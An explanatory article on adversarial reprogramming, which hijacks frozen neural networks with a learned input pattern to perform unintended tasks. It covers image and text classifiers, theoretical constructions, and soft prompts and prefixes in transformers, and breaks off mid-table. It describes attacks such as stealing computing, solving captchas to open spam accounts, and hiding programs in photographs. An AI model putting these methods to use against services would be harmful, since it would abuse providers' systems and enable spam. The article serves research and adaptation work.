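# Why adversarial reprogramming works, when it fails, and how to distinguish the two

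## What adversarial reprogramming is and how its success is measured

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network perform a task it was not trained for, without altering the network. The user trains one fixed pattern, adds it to every input of the new task, and treats the network's ordinary outputs as answers to that task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the technique in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They got networks that recognise objects in photographs to read handwritten digits by adding only a frame of coloured pixels around each input. They presented this as an attack on machine-learning services, but much of the later work uses the same procedure to adapt large models because it takes little compute.

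### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and picks one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier does this through layers of simple arithmetic determined by numbers called weights. The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit of class k. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. For example, if three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier picks the first class.

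A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is on an input with a known label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the example, this loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and repeats such steps over many examples. Reprogramming keeps the weights fixed and needs only the gradient with respect to the input, which is computed the same way and has one slope for each colour channel of each pixel.

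### The pipeline

Someone who reprograms a network leaves it untouched and works on either side of it. The network is the *source model*, and the task its makers trained it for is the *source task*; the new task is the *target task*. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, write the whole arrangement as h ∘ f_S ∘ g, which runs from right to left:

x → g(x) → f_S(g(x)) → h(f_S(g(x)))

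Here x is a target input. The *input transformation* g turns it into something of the size and format that the source model accepts. Then comes f_S, the source model with its weights frozen, and finally the *output mapping* h, which translates the model's output into a target label. Only g and h are open to adjustment. (The letters vary between papers. Elsayed and colleagues write h_f for the input side and h_g for the output side, and their h_g runs backwards, from target labels to source labels, because the loss needs it in that direction.)

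In its most common form, g pads the target input with zeros to the size of the source inputs and adds the *program*, a learned pattern that is the same for every input. A *mask*, a grid of zeros and ones, fixes the positions that the program may change. Chen (2022) gives two conditions for this to work in *Model Reprogramming*, an overview of the method: the target inputs must be no larger than the source inputs, and the target task must have no more classes than the source task. The first condition leaves room for padding, and the second allows each target class to have at least one source class of its own.

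### One digit through the 2018 set-up

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. One of their target tasks was MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A handwritten 3 from MNIST is therefore much smaller than the input to Inception V3, one of the six networks, which measures 299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels.

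The digit goes in the centre of an otherwise empty picture of that size, X̃, and covers less than one per cent of its area. The rest belongs to the program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for every pixel and colour channel. M is the mask, with 0 in the central square and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, which is also the range of the pixel values that the network takes. Since tanh(0) is 0, the program P does not change the digit in the central square, and about 266,000 numbers remain for the user to learn. The network receives the sum, X_adv = X̃ + P. Elsayed and colleagues masked the centre only to make the pictures easier to look at, and a pattern that lies on top of the target image is also a program.

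The source model processes this picture like any other and gives 1,000 probabilities. The output mapping assigns the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten digits. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adopts the ordering from this set-up, in which 0 is a tench, 1 a goldfish, 2 a white shark, 3 a tiger shark, and so on up to 9, an ostrich. The network is therefore correct if it classifies a picture with a 3 in the middle as a tiger shark. The pairing is arbitrary, though a better choice of labels can raise the accuracy.

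Learning the program means looking for the W that makes the following sum as small as possible, on average over the training digits:

−log Pr(h_g(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives "tiger shark" a high probability for a 3. The second is the sum of the squares of the entries of W, multiplied by a constant λ, which was 0.05 for these six networks on MNIST. It penalises large entries to discourage a program that merely memorises the training digits. At each step the optimiser takes 400 digits, computes the gradient of the sum of the two terms with respect to W, and changes W slightly in the direction that reduces the sum. The MNIST programs took 60,000 steps, or 400 passes through the training set. Afterwards the user needs to keep only P and the list of ten labels. To classify a new digit, the user does one addition and one lookup,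 and the source model does the rest of the computation.

The other two tasks followed the same recipe. For the counting task Elsayed and colleagues drew images of 36 by 36 pixels with between one and ten white squares on a grid of 16 places, and tested each program on 100,000 sampled images. The last task was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and lorries. These are the accuracies in per cent:

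| Source model | Counting squares | MNIST, test images | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |

Blind guessing would score about 10 per cent on each task. A fixed frame could not do this in a linear network, where it would only add a constant to each logit, so its success here is remarkable. Networks with random weights mostly did far worse. The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive. The six networks correctly label 76 to 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs when choosing among 1,000 classes, but with a program around the image they correctly labelled only 59 to 69 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, with ten classes to choose from. Elsayed and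 colleagues compared this to the accuracy a plain fully connected network typically reaches. They left open whether a better program exists that their search failed to find.

### From an attack to a way of adapting models

The word "adversarial" comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err. Before 2018, such attacks either made the model's answer wrong or forced a specific answer the attacker chose. In reprogramming, the attacker does not need to know the right answer to any new input, because the hijacked network computes it. The alteration also does not have to be small.

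Elsayed and colleagues worried that attackers might use reprogramming to steal computing or to make a service do a task that its provider forbids. For example, an attacker might steal computing by reprogramming the image classifier behind an online photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that keep automated programs out of websites, and so open spam accounts. They also showed that an attacker could hide the reprogramming. They shuffled the pixels in an image of a digit, scaled the digit and the adversarial program down to faint speckle, and added both to an ordinary photograph. The network could still read the digits, but less accurately.

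The 2018 attacker, however, had access to the network's weights and could therefore compute exact gradients. Someone who can only send queries to a service has to estimate the gradient by trying many slightly different programs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, measured how well this works. BlackVIP, an existing query-only method, needed on the order of 100 million calls and more than 30 hours to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a set of flower photographs. CLIP's accuracy was 70.6 per cent with the resulting program and 71.3 per cent without any program. On GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, the method gained 0.7 percentage points. Stealing computing by these methods therefore seems hardly worthwhile for an attacker without the weights. Theft is a more serious concern where a service runs a model whose weights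 are public, since the attacker can learn the program on a private copy and then use it on the service.

Benign uses of the technique appeared within about two years, and Chen's overview calls them *model reprogramming*. Its examples include speech models that classify time series and language models that work on molecules. In another example, an ImageNet classifier sorts brain-connectivity graphs by whether the person has autism, with "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" all counting as a positive answer. Reprogramming is most attractive when labelled data are scarce. Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, continues training its weights, often many millions of them, while reprogramming trains far fewer numbers. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this is why reprogramming had beaten fine-tuning in some earlier experiments with little data. Reprogramming also leaves the model unchanged,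 so it can still do its original task.

Adversarial reprogramming got a second name from work on language models, which users steer with prompts. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) called a learned pattern in pixel space a *visual prompt*, because it does for an image model roughly what a prompt does for a language model. They enlarged each target image to the full input size and laid a learned border 30 pixels wide over its edges. With CLIP, which already accepts a written description of each class, the border raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 54.2 to 78.2 per cent. A linear probe, which trains one new linear layer on the model's internal features, reached 83.1 per cent, and fine-tuning reached 86.9. The visual prompt's strong result depended a good deal on CLIP, since with ordinary image classifiers, the kind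 that Elsayed and colleagues had used, it trailed the linear probe by some 40 points.

*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that different research communities use "prompt tuning" and "model reprogramming" interchangeably or with conflicting definitions. The survey groups model reprogramming with prompt tuning, which learns vectors that go in front of a model's embedded input, and with in-context learning, where the user supplies instructions or worked examples. In all three, the weights stay frozen and the user changes the input, and sometimes how to interpret the output.

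Adversarial reprogramming is a popular practical method, but not the best available. In *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still find a noticeable gap between visual prompting and conventional fine-tuning, and they get better accuracy by adding the learned pattern to an intermediate layer. Security researchers also still use the idea. *ReproMIA* (2026) applies it to membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

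### What counts as success

The standard measure is *reprogramming accuracy*, the share of held-out target inputs that the network classifies correctly with the program applied. Zheng and colleagues learned each program from 5,000 training images and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images. They describe reprogramming as working remarkably well at 90 per cent or more, poorly at around 50, and not at all at 30 or less. Those bands suit tasks with ten equally common classes, but with two classes, random guessing would already score about 50 per cent.

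Reprogramming succeeds when the network's answers to new target inputs depend on the content of those inputs in the way the target task requires. The program must also cause this dependence, so that removing the program lowers accuracy. The measure of success is supposed to capture both conditions.

Overfitting occurs when the program and the output mapping fit accidental features of the examples used to learn them. Accuracy is then high on those examples but much lower on new ones.

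A trigger effect occurs when the program pushes the network's output to a fixed answer, almost regardless of the target input it accompanies.

We can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone. Memorising and learning can produce the same accuracy on training examples, which is why some inputs are held out. But low accuracy on held-out inputs can also have more than one cause. Ye, Chen and Liu split the error above the lowest possible on the task into two parts. The *approximation error* is the part that would remain even with the best available program and output mapping and unlimited data. The *estimation error* is the part added by learning them from a finite sample. Suppose the best possible classifier errs on 2 per cent of inputs, the best program on 12 per cent and the learned program on 40 per cent. The approximation error is then 10 percentage points and the estimation error 28.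 If the best program instead erred on 30 per cent, the approximation error would be 28 points and the estimation error 10, but the reprogramming accuracy would still be 60 per cent. More training data would help a good deal in the first case but much less in the second.

The accuracy produced by a trigger effect depends on the mix of classes. If nine in ten target inputs belong to one class, a program that forces that answer every time scores 90 per cent. Making the classes equal in size prevents such a high score, but accuracy remains ambiguous. With ten equal classes, a score of 50 per cent could come from a network that is right half the time on each class, or from one that recognises four classes perfectly and assigns everything else to a fifth. Such lumping is common. Before learning any program, Zheng and colleagues padded the target images with zeros and tabulated true classes against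 predicted ones. Their networks often assigned nearly all the images to one class or a few, and accuracy was around 10 per cent.

Even when accuracy on held-out inputs is high and honestly measured, the program may contribute little to it. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, compared pipelines on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small ImageNet network. Training a program and a linear output mapping together for 200 passes through the data gave 72.1 per cent accuracy. Leaving the program at its untrained starting value and fitting an output mapping to all 1,000 logits in a single pass gave 86.2 per cent. Training the program for twenty further passes added nothing. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the pipeline that trained program and mapping together from the start did best, with 82.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 for the untrained program and 77.0 after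 the twenty further passes.

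## How a fixed pattern can change what a frozen network computes

A program is the same for every target input, so it contains no information about any particular one. For reprogramming to work, the program has to change how the frozen network responds to differences between inputs. It can do this in a network with nonlinear neurons by switching some of them off, but it can't do it in a linear model.

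### Why reprogramming fails on a linear model

A linear model multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Elsayed and colleagues consider a linear model whose input consists of the target input x followed by the program p. Its weights then fall into two groups, v_x for the positions of the target input and v_p for the positions of the program, and the score is

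v_x · x + v_p · p

where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The term v_p · p is a single number that does not depend on x. A different program gives a different number, but it leaves the weights v_x as they were, so the model treats the target input exactly as before. Laying the program on top of the target input doesn't help either, since v · (x + p) equals v · x + v · p.

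Suppose the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero, and three target inputs A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and −2. The program can only raise or lower all three scores by the same amount, so it can make the model answer "yes" to none of them, to A alone, to A and B, or to all three. No program can make it answer "yes" to B alone, because A always scores 2 points more than B. The program can therefore produce four of the eight ways to divide three inputs between "yes" and "no". With m inputs, it can produce at most m + 1 of the 2^m ways, however many pixels it has.

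In a linear classifier with several classes, the program may add a different constant to each logit, but these constants are the same for every input. It therefore multiplies the odds of one class against another by a factor that does not depend on the input.

A program can still raise the accuracy of a linear model. The model may score every 3 above every 8 but put all the digits in one class because its threshold is in the wrong place. The program can fix this by shifting the scores, but only because the weights already separate the digits.

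An ordinary adversarial example avoids this obstacle because the attacker designs the change for a single image and only has to push one class's score past another's. Elsayed and colleagues point out that attacks based on a linear approximation of the network are enough to cause high error rates. In reprogramming, one pattern has to move some inputs towards one answer and other inputs towards another, so it must interact with the input.

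### A network of two neurons

In many networks the interaction comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). Two such neurons are enough to show the effect. Take a frozen network that has two input positions and computes ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂). The target input x is either 1 or −1. The input transformation writes it as the pair (x, −x) and adds the program (p₁, p₂), so the network's output is

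ReLU(x + p₁) + ReLU(−x + p₂)

| Program (p₁, p₂) | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (−5, −5) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 10 |

With the program (0, 0), the network gives the same output for both inputs, because each input activates one neuron and the sum is the same. The program (0, −1) lowers the second neuron's input by 1, so that neuron stays at zero for both values of x. Only the first neuron still responds, so the network detects x = 1. The program (−1, 0) keeps the first neuron at zero instead, so the network detects x = −1, with the same weights in all three cases.

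A linear score x + p doesn't allow this, because x = 1 scores 1 + p and x = −1 scores −1 + p, so x = 1 scores 2 points more under every program. If we remove the ReLUs from the two-neuron network, the output becomes (x + p₁) + (−x + p₂) = p₁ + p₂, which doesn't depend on x.

The last two rows of the table show that a program can be too large. A strongly negative program switches both neurons off for every input, while a strongly positive one keeps both on, so the network behaves like its linear version. In both cases the output is the same for every x, which is a small example of the trigger effect. The useful programs lie between these extremes, where a neuron's state depends on both the program and the input.

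### The program as a set of biases

The same thing happens in the first layer of a larger network. A neuron with weights w receives w · (x + p) = w · x + w · p. Since w · p is the same for every target input, it acts as a *bias*, a constant that shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active. Elsayed and colleagues describe their program as equivalent to a first-layer bias and note that it still succeeds at the counting task.

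In their networks, though, the program and the target image interact mostly after the first layer. Each first-layer neuron of Inception V3 receives only a 3-by-3-pixel patch. A neuron whose patch lies entirely within the digit gets no input from the surrounding frame, so the frame does not change its bias. Neurons in later layers combine information from increasingly large areas, so the frame can affect how the network processes the digit.

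Depth also increases the number of behaviours a program might produce. Elsayed and colleagues cite work by Maithra Raghu and others showing that the number of distinct output patterns along a one-dimensional path of inputs can grow exponentially with the number of layers, depending on the network's settings.

In their study of learnability, Ye and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of different lists of source labels that a classifier can assign to m target inputs as an additive program varies. For a linear classifier with K classes and a program of q adjustable numbers, the bound is (1 + mK(K − 1))^q. In a ReLU network, each hidden layer of n neurons multiplies the bound by up to (1 + 2mn)^q, so it rises exponentially with depth. The bound can be very loose, since for a linear model with two classes it is (1 + 2m)^q, although the true count is at most m + 1. The formulas therefore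 allow deeper networks many more behaviours, but they don't establish that any of those behaviours is useful.

### Building a program by hand

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that useful programs do exist for one family of networks. They study networks with two layers:

N(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k · x)

The input x has d numbers, and the network's hidden layer has k neurons, where k is the network's *width*. Neuron j has a list of d first-layer weights, w_j, and one second-layer weight, a_j. Each entry of w_j is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The sign of N(x) is the network's answer. The network is untrained, so there are no features from a source task for the program to exploit.

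The target task comes from a *Bernoulli data model*, which Englert and Lazić adapted from earlier work on adversarial robustness. It resembles classifying black-and-white images where one class is a template and the other is its negative. The template φ is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. To generate an example, one chooses the label y to be 1 or −1 with equal probability, multiplies the template by y and by a scale factor ρ (the radius), and then flips the sign of each pixel independently with probability 1/2 − τ. A smaller τ makes the task harder. At τ = 1/2 no pixel flips and the task is trivial, while with τ close to 0 each pixel is almost a coin toss. Englert and Lazić chose this model with MNIST in mind, because most pixels in its digits are nearly black or nearly white.

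A task of this kind can be easy even when the images look like noise. With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.05, 45 per cent of the pixels flip on average, which leaves 5,500 that match the correct template. This number typically varies by only about 50 between images, so anyone who has the template can classify nearly every image by counting matches. The random network does not contain the template, so the program has to make up for that.

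Englert and Lazić first classify neuron j as *helpful* if a_j (w_j · φ) is positive and *unhelpful* if it is negative. A neuron with a positive a_j raises the output whenever it is active. If w_j · φ is also positive, the neuron responds more strongly to the positive class on average, so it raises the output where the output should be high. If w_j · φ is negative, the neuron responds more strongly to the negative class and raises the output where it should be low. A neuron with a negative a_j lowers the output when active, so it is helpful if it responds more strongly to the negative class.

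Each neuron has an even chance of being helpful, so without a program the helpful and unhelpful neurons tend to cancel out. The average accuracy over all such random networks is 50 per cent, because reversing the signs of all the a_j reverses every answer and gives an equally likely network.

The program should therefore leave the helpful neurons alone and suppress the unhelpful ones. Englert and Lazić write the biases they want as a list p′. Its entry is 0 for each helpful neuron and −√(d/k⁻) for each unhelpful one, where k⁻ is the number of unhelpful neurons. A program p produces these biases if w_j · p equals the j-th entry of p′ for every neuron. With the weight lists stacked as the rows of a matrix W, this condition is

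Wp = p′

which is a system of k linear equations in d unknowns. Solving it gives the program, with no training at all. The user needs the network's first-layer weights, the signs of its second-layer weights and the template, but no examples of the target task.

For instance, suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, about 50 of them unhelpful, and every pixel is 1 or −1, so that ρ is 100. Then w_j · x typically lies between −2 and 2, because its standard deviation over the random weights is 1. The program gives each unhelpful neuron a bias of −√(10,000/50), or about −14, so these neurons almost never activate and the helpful neurons determine the output. If the user wants the opposite labels, the helpful neurons become the unhelpful ones and vice versa, and a different program makes the same network perform the reversed task, as in the two-neuron example.

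When the network is much narrower than its input, the length of the program p (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is probably close to √d. In the example this is about 100, so a typical entry of p is about as large as a pixel value in the image.

### Why the width matters

The construction requires the network's width k to be no greater than the input dimension d. When k ≤ d and the weights are random, the rows of W are linearly independent with probability 1, so the equations have a solution for any list of biases. If there are more neurons than inputs, there are more equations than unknowns, so the user can no longer set each neuron's bias separately, and in general no program produces exactly the biases in p′.

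This condition is sufficient for reprogramming but not necessary. Suppose the two-neuron network had only one input position, with weights 1 and −1, so that it computes ReLU(x + p) + ReLU(−x − p). Its width, 2, now exceeds its input dimension, 1. The biases are p and −p, so no program can produce the pair (0, −1) from the table. But p = 1 gives an output of 2 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, and p = −1 swaps these outputs. The network can still be reprogrammed, but with different biases from those used in the construction.

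Englert and Lazić let the program change every input position, including those that hold the target image. The condition is stricter if a mask limits the program to a frame, because only the frame's pixels are then unknowns, and there must be at least as many of them as neurons.

Real image classifiers often don't meet the condition. Inception V3 takes about 268,000 numbers as input, and its first layer applies 32 filters at 149 by 149 positions, so that layer has about 710,000 neurons. Neurons at different positions also share weights, so the equations are not independent. The construction therefore doesn't directly explain why Elsayed and colleagues could reprogram Inception V3.

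### How accurate the reprogrammed network is

Once the unhelpful neurons are off, the helpful ones must still produce the correct answer. Englert and Lazić show that the helpful neurons' combined output is close to a multiple of φ · x, which measures how well the image matches the template. Each helpful neuron's response has a part that comes from the match and a part that comes from the rest of the image. The parts from the match all push the output in the correct direction, while the other parts partly cancel, so the sum of the match parts grows faster with the network's width. The signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to τ√k, so a harder task, which has a smaller τ, needs a wider network.

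The unhelpful neurons limit how large the radius ρ can be. A larger ρ makes w_j · x vary more, while the bias in p′ stays the same. In the example with 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, raising ρ from 100 to 1,000 increases the standard deviation of w_j · x from 1 to 10. A bias of −14 is then only 1.4 standard deviations below zero, and many unhelpful neurons become active again. To prevent this, ρ must stay well below d/√k, which is 1,000 here. ρ has no corresponding lower limit, because the helpful neurons have no bias and a fainter image shrinks their combined output without changing its sign.

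Corollary 1 of the paper states these conditions as growth rates. Let the input dimension d increase, let the width k grow in proportion to d^α, let the radius ρ grow no faster than d^β, and let the difficulty 1/τ grow without limit but no faster than d^δ. The exponents lie between 0 and 1 and must satisfy

β < 1 − α/2 and δ < α/2

Then the expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network approaches 100 per cent as d grows. The conditions limit how fast the radius (the scale of the images) and the difficulty (the noise) can grow for a given width. If the width grows like √d, the radius must grow more slowly than d^(3/4) and the difficulty more slowly than d^(1/4). If the width grows in proportion to d, both must grow more slowly than √d. Greater width therefore allows harder tasks but requires smaller radii.

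The accuracy in the corollary is an average over random networks as well as over images, so a few networks may still do badly. Englert and Lazić prove a similar result for two classes whose points form round Gaussian clouds with opposite centres.

The guarantee applies to very large networks. With the constants from the proof, guaranteeing an expected accuracy of 90 per cent requires about 12,000 neurons even if no pixels flip, and about 1.2 million if 45 per cent of them do. The network must also have at least as many inputs as neurons. Constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, so the construction may well succeed in much smaller networks, but the corollary doesn't establish this. It is useful because it confirms the mechanism.

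### How much biases alone can do

A Bernoulli task has only two classes and a single template, so it doesn't show how complex a computation switching neurons off can produce. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general result for biases that the user can set freely. A network with one hidden layer and random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired when only the hidden neurons' biases are changed, provided the layer is wide enough. Like Englert and Lazić's proof, theirs relies on turning neurons off. A sufficiently wide random layer will, with high probability, contain a group of neurons whose weights nearly match those of a network that computes the desired function, and strongly negative biases silence all the others.

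The proof requires enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues regard it as a proof of existence only. Their experiments needed far fewer neurons. They took one network with 32,000 hidden neurons and a single set of random weights, and learned separate biases for each of seven image tasks, including MNIST and a set of clothing pictures. On most tasks, it did about as well as a network of the same size whose roughly 25 million parameters were all trained. It was significantly worse only on handwritten Japanese characters.

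Another experiment compared learned biases with learned on-off switches on the same random network of 10,000 neurons. On MNIST, the biases reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, while the switches reached 91.9 per cent and left about 4,500 neurons on. So choosing which neurons to use was enough to achieve most of what the biases did on this task.

A program has much less freedom than a list of biases. It affects the biases only through Wp, so it can control at most d of them independently. A program added to the 28 by 28 pixel images in the seven-task experiment would have 784 adjustable numbers with which to set 32,000 biases, so it could not produce most combinations of biases. The theorem of Williams and colleagues requires a very wide layer, while the construction of Englert and Lazić requires one no wider than the input. Neither result shows that a program can make a random network compute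 an arbitrary function.

### What the proof leaves open

Englert and Lazić suggest extending their analysis to deeper networks. Their method relies on the program adding a fixed number to each neuron's input, which happens only in the first layer. Inputs to the second hidden layer have already passed through ReLUs, so the program's effect on them depends on the target input. The user can no longer find the program by solving a system of linear equations.

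The proof also doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a program. Englert and Lazić calculate the program from the weights and the template, whereas in practice people learn it from labelled examples. Good programs exist for wide enough two-layer random networks and Bernoulli tasks, so poor results there would mean the search had missed them. It is still unknown whether Elsayed and colleagues' search missed better programs for the deep networks they used.

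The result also does not carry over to trained networks, whose weights are not random. Englert and Lazić prove that training can make reprogramming fail in some two-layer networks. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) analyses trained source models with neural tangent kernel theory, which describes a network by how similarly it responds to pairs of inputs. The paper relates a model's performance to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of these similarities. This eigenvalue is close to zero when the network hardly distinguishes some of the inputs. Under additional assumptions, the smallest eigenvalues for the source model and the reprogrammed model are proportional, which links the two models' performance. Unlike Englert and Lazić's construction, this approach does not identify which neurons a program switches off.

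## What a learned prompt can and cannot change in a transformer

Text models are harder to reprogram than image models because words are discrete. A pattern added to an image can be adjusted in small steps by following the gradient, but a word can only be replaced with another word. Researchers first got around this by translating the target text into words the source model knows. With transformers, the networks behind current language models, they usually place learned vectors in front of the text instead.

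### Reprogramming text classifiers by replacing words

A text model splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and accepts only the tokens in its vocabulary. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) learned a table of scores for replacing each token of the target text with one from the source model's vocabulary. The replacement depends on the token and the two tokens on each side of it. For each of these five positions, the table has a score for every pairing of a target token with a source token. To replace a token, the program adds the five corresponding lists of scores, converts the sums into probabilities with softmax, and draws a source token at random according to those probabilities.

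A random draw has no gradient, so during training Neekhara and colleagues gave the source model a weighted blend of all its tokens instead. They gradually shifted the weight until nearly all of it was on one token. The output mapping paired each target class with one source class, as in the image experiments.

They tested three kinds of classifier. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, a Bi-LSTM does this in both directions, and a CNN applies filters to short stretches of text. The target tasks were to sort surnames by language (five classes), questions by the kind of answer they ask for (six classes), and Arabic tweets by sentiment (two classes). These are the accuracies in per cent, with the result for a random-weight network after each slash:

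| Source task | Target task | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames | 97.03 / 44.33 | 99.66 / 63.14 | 99.22 / 93.06 |
| Questions | Tweets | 87.50 / 50.00 | 83.50 / 70.00 | 87.25 / 76.25 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 95.23 / 28.23 | 97.15 / 80.01 | 97.61 / 33.45 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Tweets | 84.75 / 51.50 | 84.25 / 69.25 | 86.50 / 60.00 |
| Film reviews | Tweets | 88.25 / 50.50 | 86.75 / 84.00 | 87.00 / 84.25 |

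Neekhara and colleagues also trained classifiers of the same kinds directly on the target tasks. These classifiers scored nearly 100 per cent on surnames, 97 to 98 on questions and 87 to 89 on tweets, and the trained networks came close to that accuracy when reprogrammed. When the attacker could see only the source model's predicted labels, reprogramming accuracy was lower in all fifteen combinations, between 69 and 95 per cent.

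The text the program produces is nonsense, but some of it is easy to interpret. With a CNN trained to classify questions, the program turned "Murphy" into a string that begins "world live exp city". The CNN classified this as a question about a place, which the output mapping translates as "Scottish". The Polish surname "Maly" also became a string beginning with "world", and the CNN put it in the same class, so it was mislabeled as Scottish.

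Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the features a network learned on its source task matter for reprogramming, though they add that badly scaled random weights could also explain the gap between trained and random networks. The random networks' high scores in some rows of the results suggest that the learned table can do part of the classification itself, because the tokens it produces vary with the input even though the table is fixed. It could replace happy words with one source token and sad words with another, leaving the source model only to distinguish those two tokens. The table is large enough to do this. For tweets and a film-review classifier, it has 5 × 955 × 10,000 entries, or about 48 million, and there were only 1,600 training tweets.

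To check whether the source model contributed anything, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer CNN with the same five-token window directly on each target task. It reached 71.51 per cent on surnames, 83.77 on questions and 74.75 on tweets, lower than every reprogrammed trained network in the table, though it beat three of the fifteen programs learned from predicted labels alone. Three of the random networks in the table also scored higher than the CNN on tweets, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the source model's training made the difference.

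### Soft prompts and prefixes

A transformer converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. A *soft prompt* is a program made of learned vectors that the user places before the embeddings of the target input. These vectors needn't correspond to any word, and because they can vary continuously, unlike tokens, the user can train them by ordinary gradient descent.

A *prefix* adds learned vectors before the input of every attention layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) found that learning vectors at the embedding layer alone gave much worse results. Longer prefixes helped up to about 200 vectors for summarising text and about 10 for describing tables in words.

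An attention layer lets each position in the text draw on the others. For a given position, it scores every position for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs an average of the positions' *value vectors*, weighted by those shares. The layer computes both the scores and the value vectors from its input, using frozen weights. Most layers have several *heads*, which do this in parallel with different weights. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately before the next attention layer.

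### The effect of a prefix on one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived what a prefix can change in this calculation. Let s_ij be the score that position i gives to position j. Without a prefix, position j receives the share

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

where the sum runs over all positions in the text. A prefix of one vector adds one more term to the sum, and the numerators stay the same because they depend only on the text and the frozen weights. If the prefix receives the share a_i, every share of the text therefore shrinks to (1 − a_i)A_ij.

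Suppose three tokens receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention in a layer, and then a prefix takes half of it. Their shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first token still gets twice as much as the second. No prefix can change this ratio in that layer, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

The layer's output at position i changes from t_i to

(1 − a_i)t_i + a_i v

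where v is the prefix's value vector, which is the same for every text. Petrov and colleagues describe this as a bias in a constant direction. The algebra is right, but the word "bias" is looser here than for the additive programs in the previous section, which shift each first-layer neuron by the same amount for every target input. The share a_i depends on the text, and the prefix also dilutes the original output. Each output moves part of the way towards v, so outputs that start in different places move in different directions.

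A prefix of several vectors mixes the original output with several value vectors, in proportions that can vary with the text. In principle, this makes it much more flexible than a single vector. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the split of attention among the prefix vectors was nearly the same for every input. They suggest that each vector has to both attract attention and supply a useful value, and that these two requirements conflict.

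The limit applies only within one layer. A prefix in the first layer changes the inputs to the second, so it can change the second layer's scores and the attention ratios between tokens. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The new score for a pair of positions contains a scaled version of the old score, plus terms that the prefix adds. None of these terms compares the contents of the two positions with each other. A prefix can therefore make some tokens attract more attention in general, whereas fine-tuning can also change which pairs of tokens match. In a full transformer, the frozen MLPs complicate these effects.

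### Tasks that a prefix can elicit

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of digits and then learned prefixes for them. The four source tasks in most of these experiments were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit.

| Source tasks | Target task | Prefix vectors | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards only | Sorting downwards | 1 | 0 |
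| All four | Any one of the four | 1 | 90 to 98 |
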